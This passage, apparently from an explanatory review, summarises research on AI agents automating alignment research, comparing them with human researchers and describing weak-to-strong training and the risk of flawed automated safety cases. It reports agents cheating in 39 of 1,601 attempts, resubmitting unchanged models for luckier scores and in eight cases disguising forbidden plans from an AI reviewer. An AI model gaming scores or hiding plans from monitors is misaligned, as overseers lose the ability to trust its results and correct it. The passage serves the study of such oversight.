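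The agents found useful methods for all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to the secret tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The agents could learn from their results and picked the best of about 150 attempts, whereas the researchers submitted their proposals without testing them.

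Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system reviewing proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from this cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised.

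Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, close to the released model's 72%. People would need this arrangement for a superintelligence, but the gap here was tiny, with the two models scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

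The agents could make progress because someone had already built a test for each problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has no such test, and that automated research could go wrong there even if the AI systems doing it were honest. The systems might produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, containing a mistake that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. Developers would then release that next system with more confidence than if they had done no research. Chen and colleagues see a similar danger in new or rare failures, because an agent can't improve its score on a test that nobody has thought to write.
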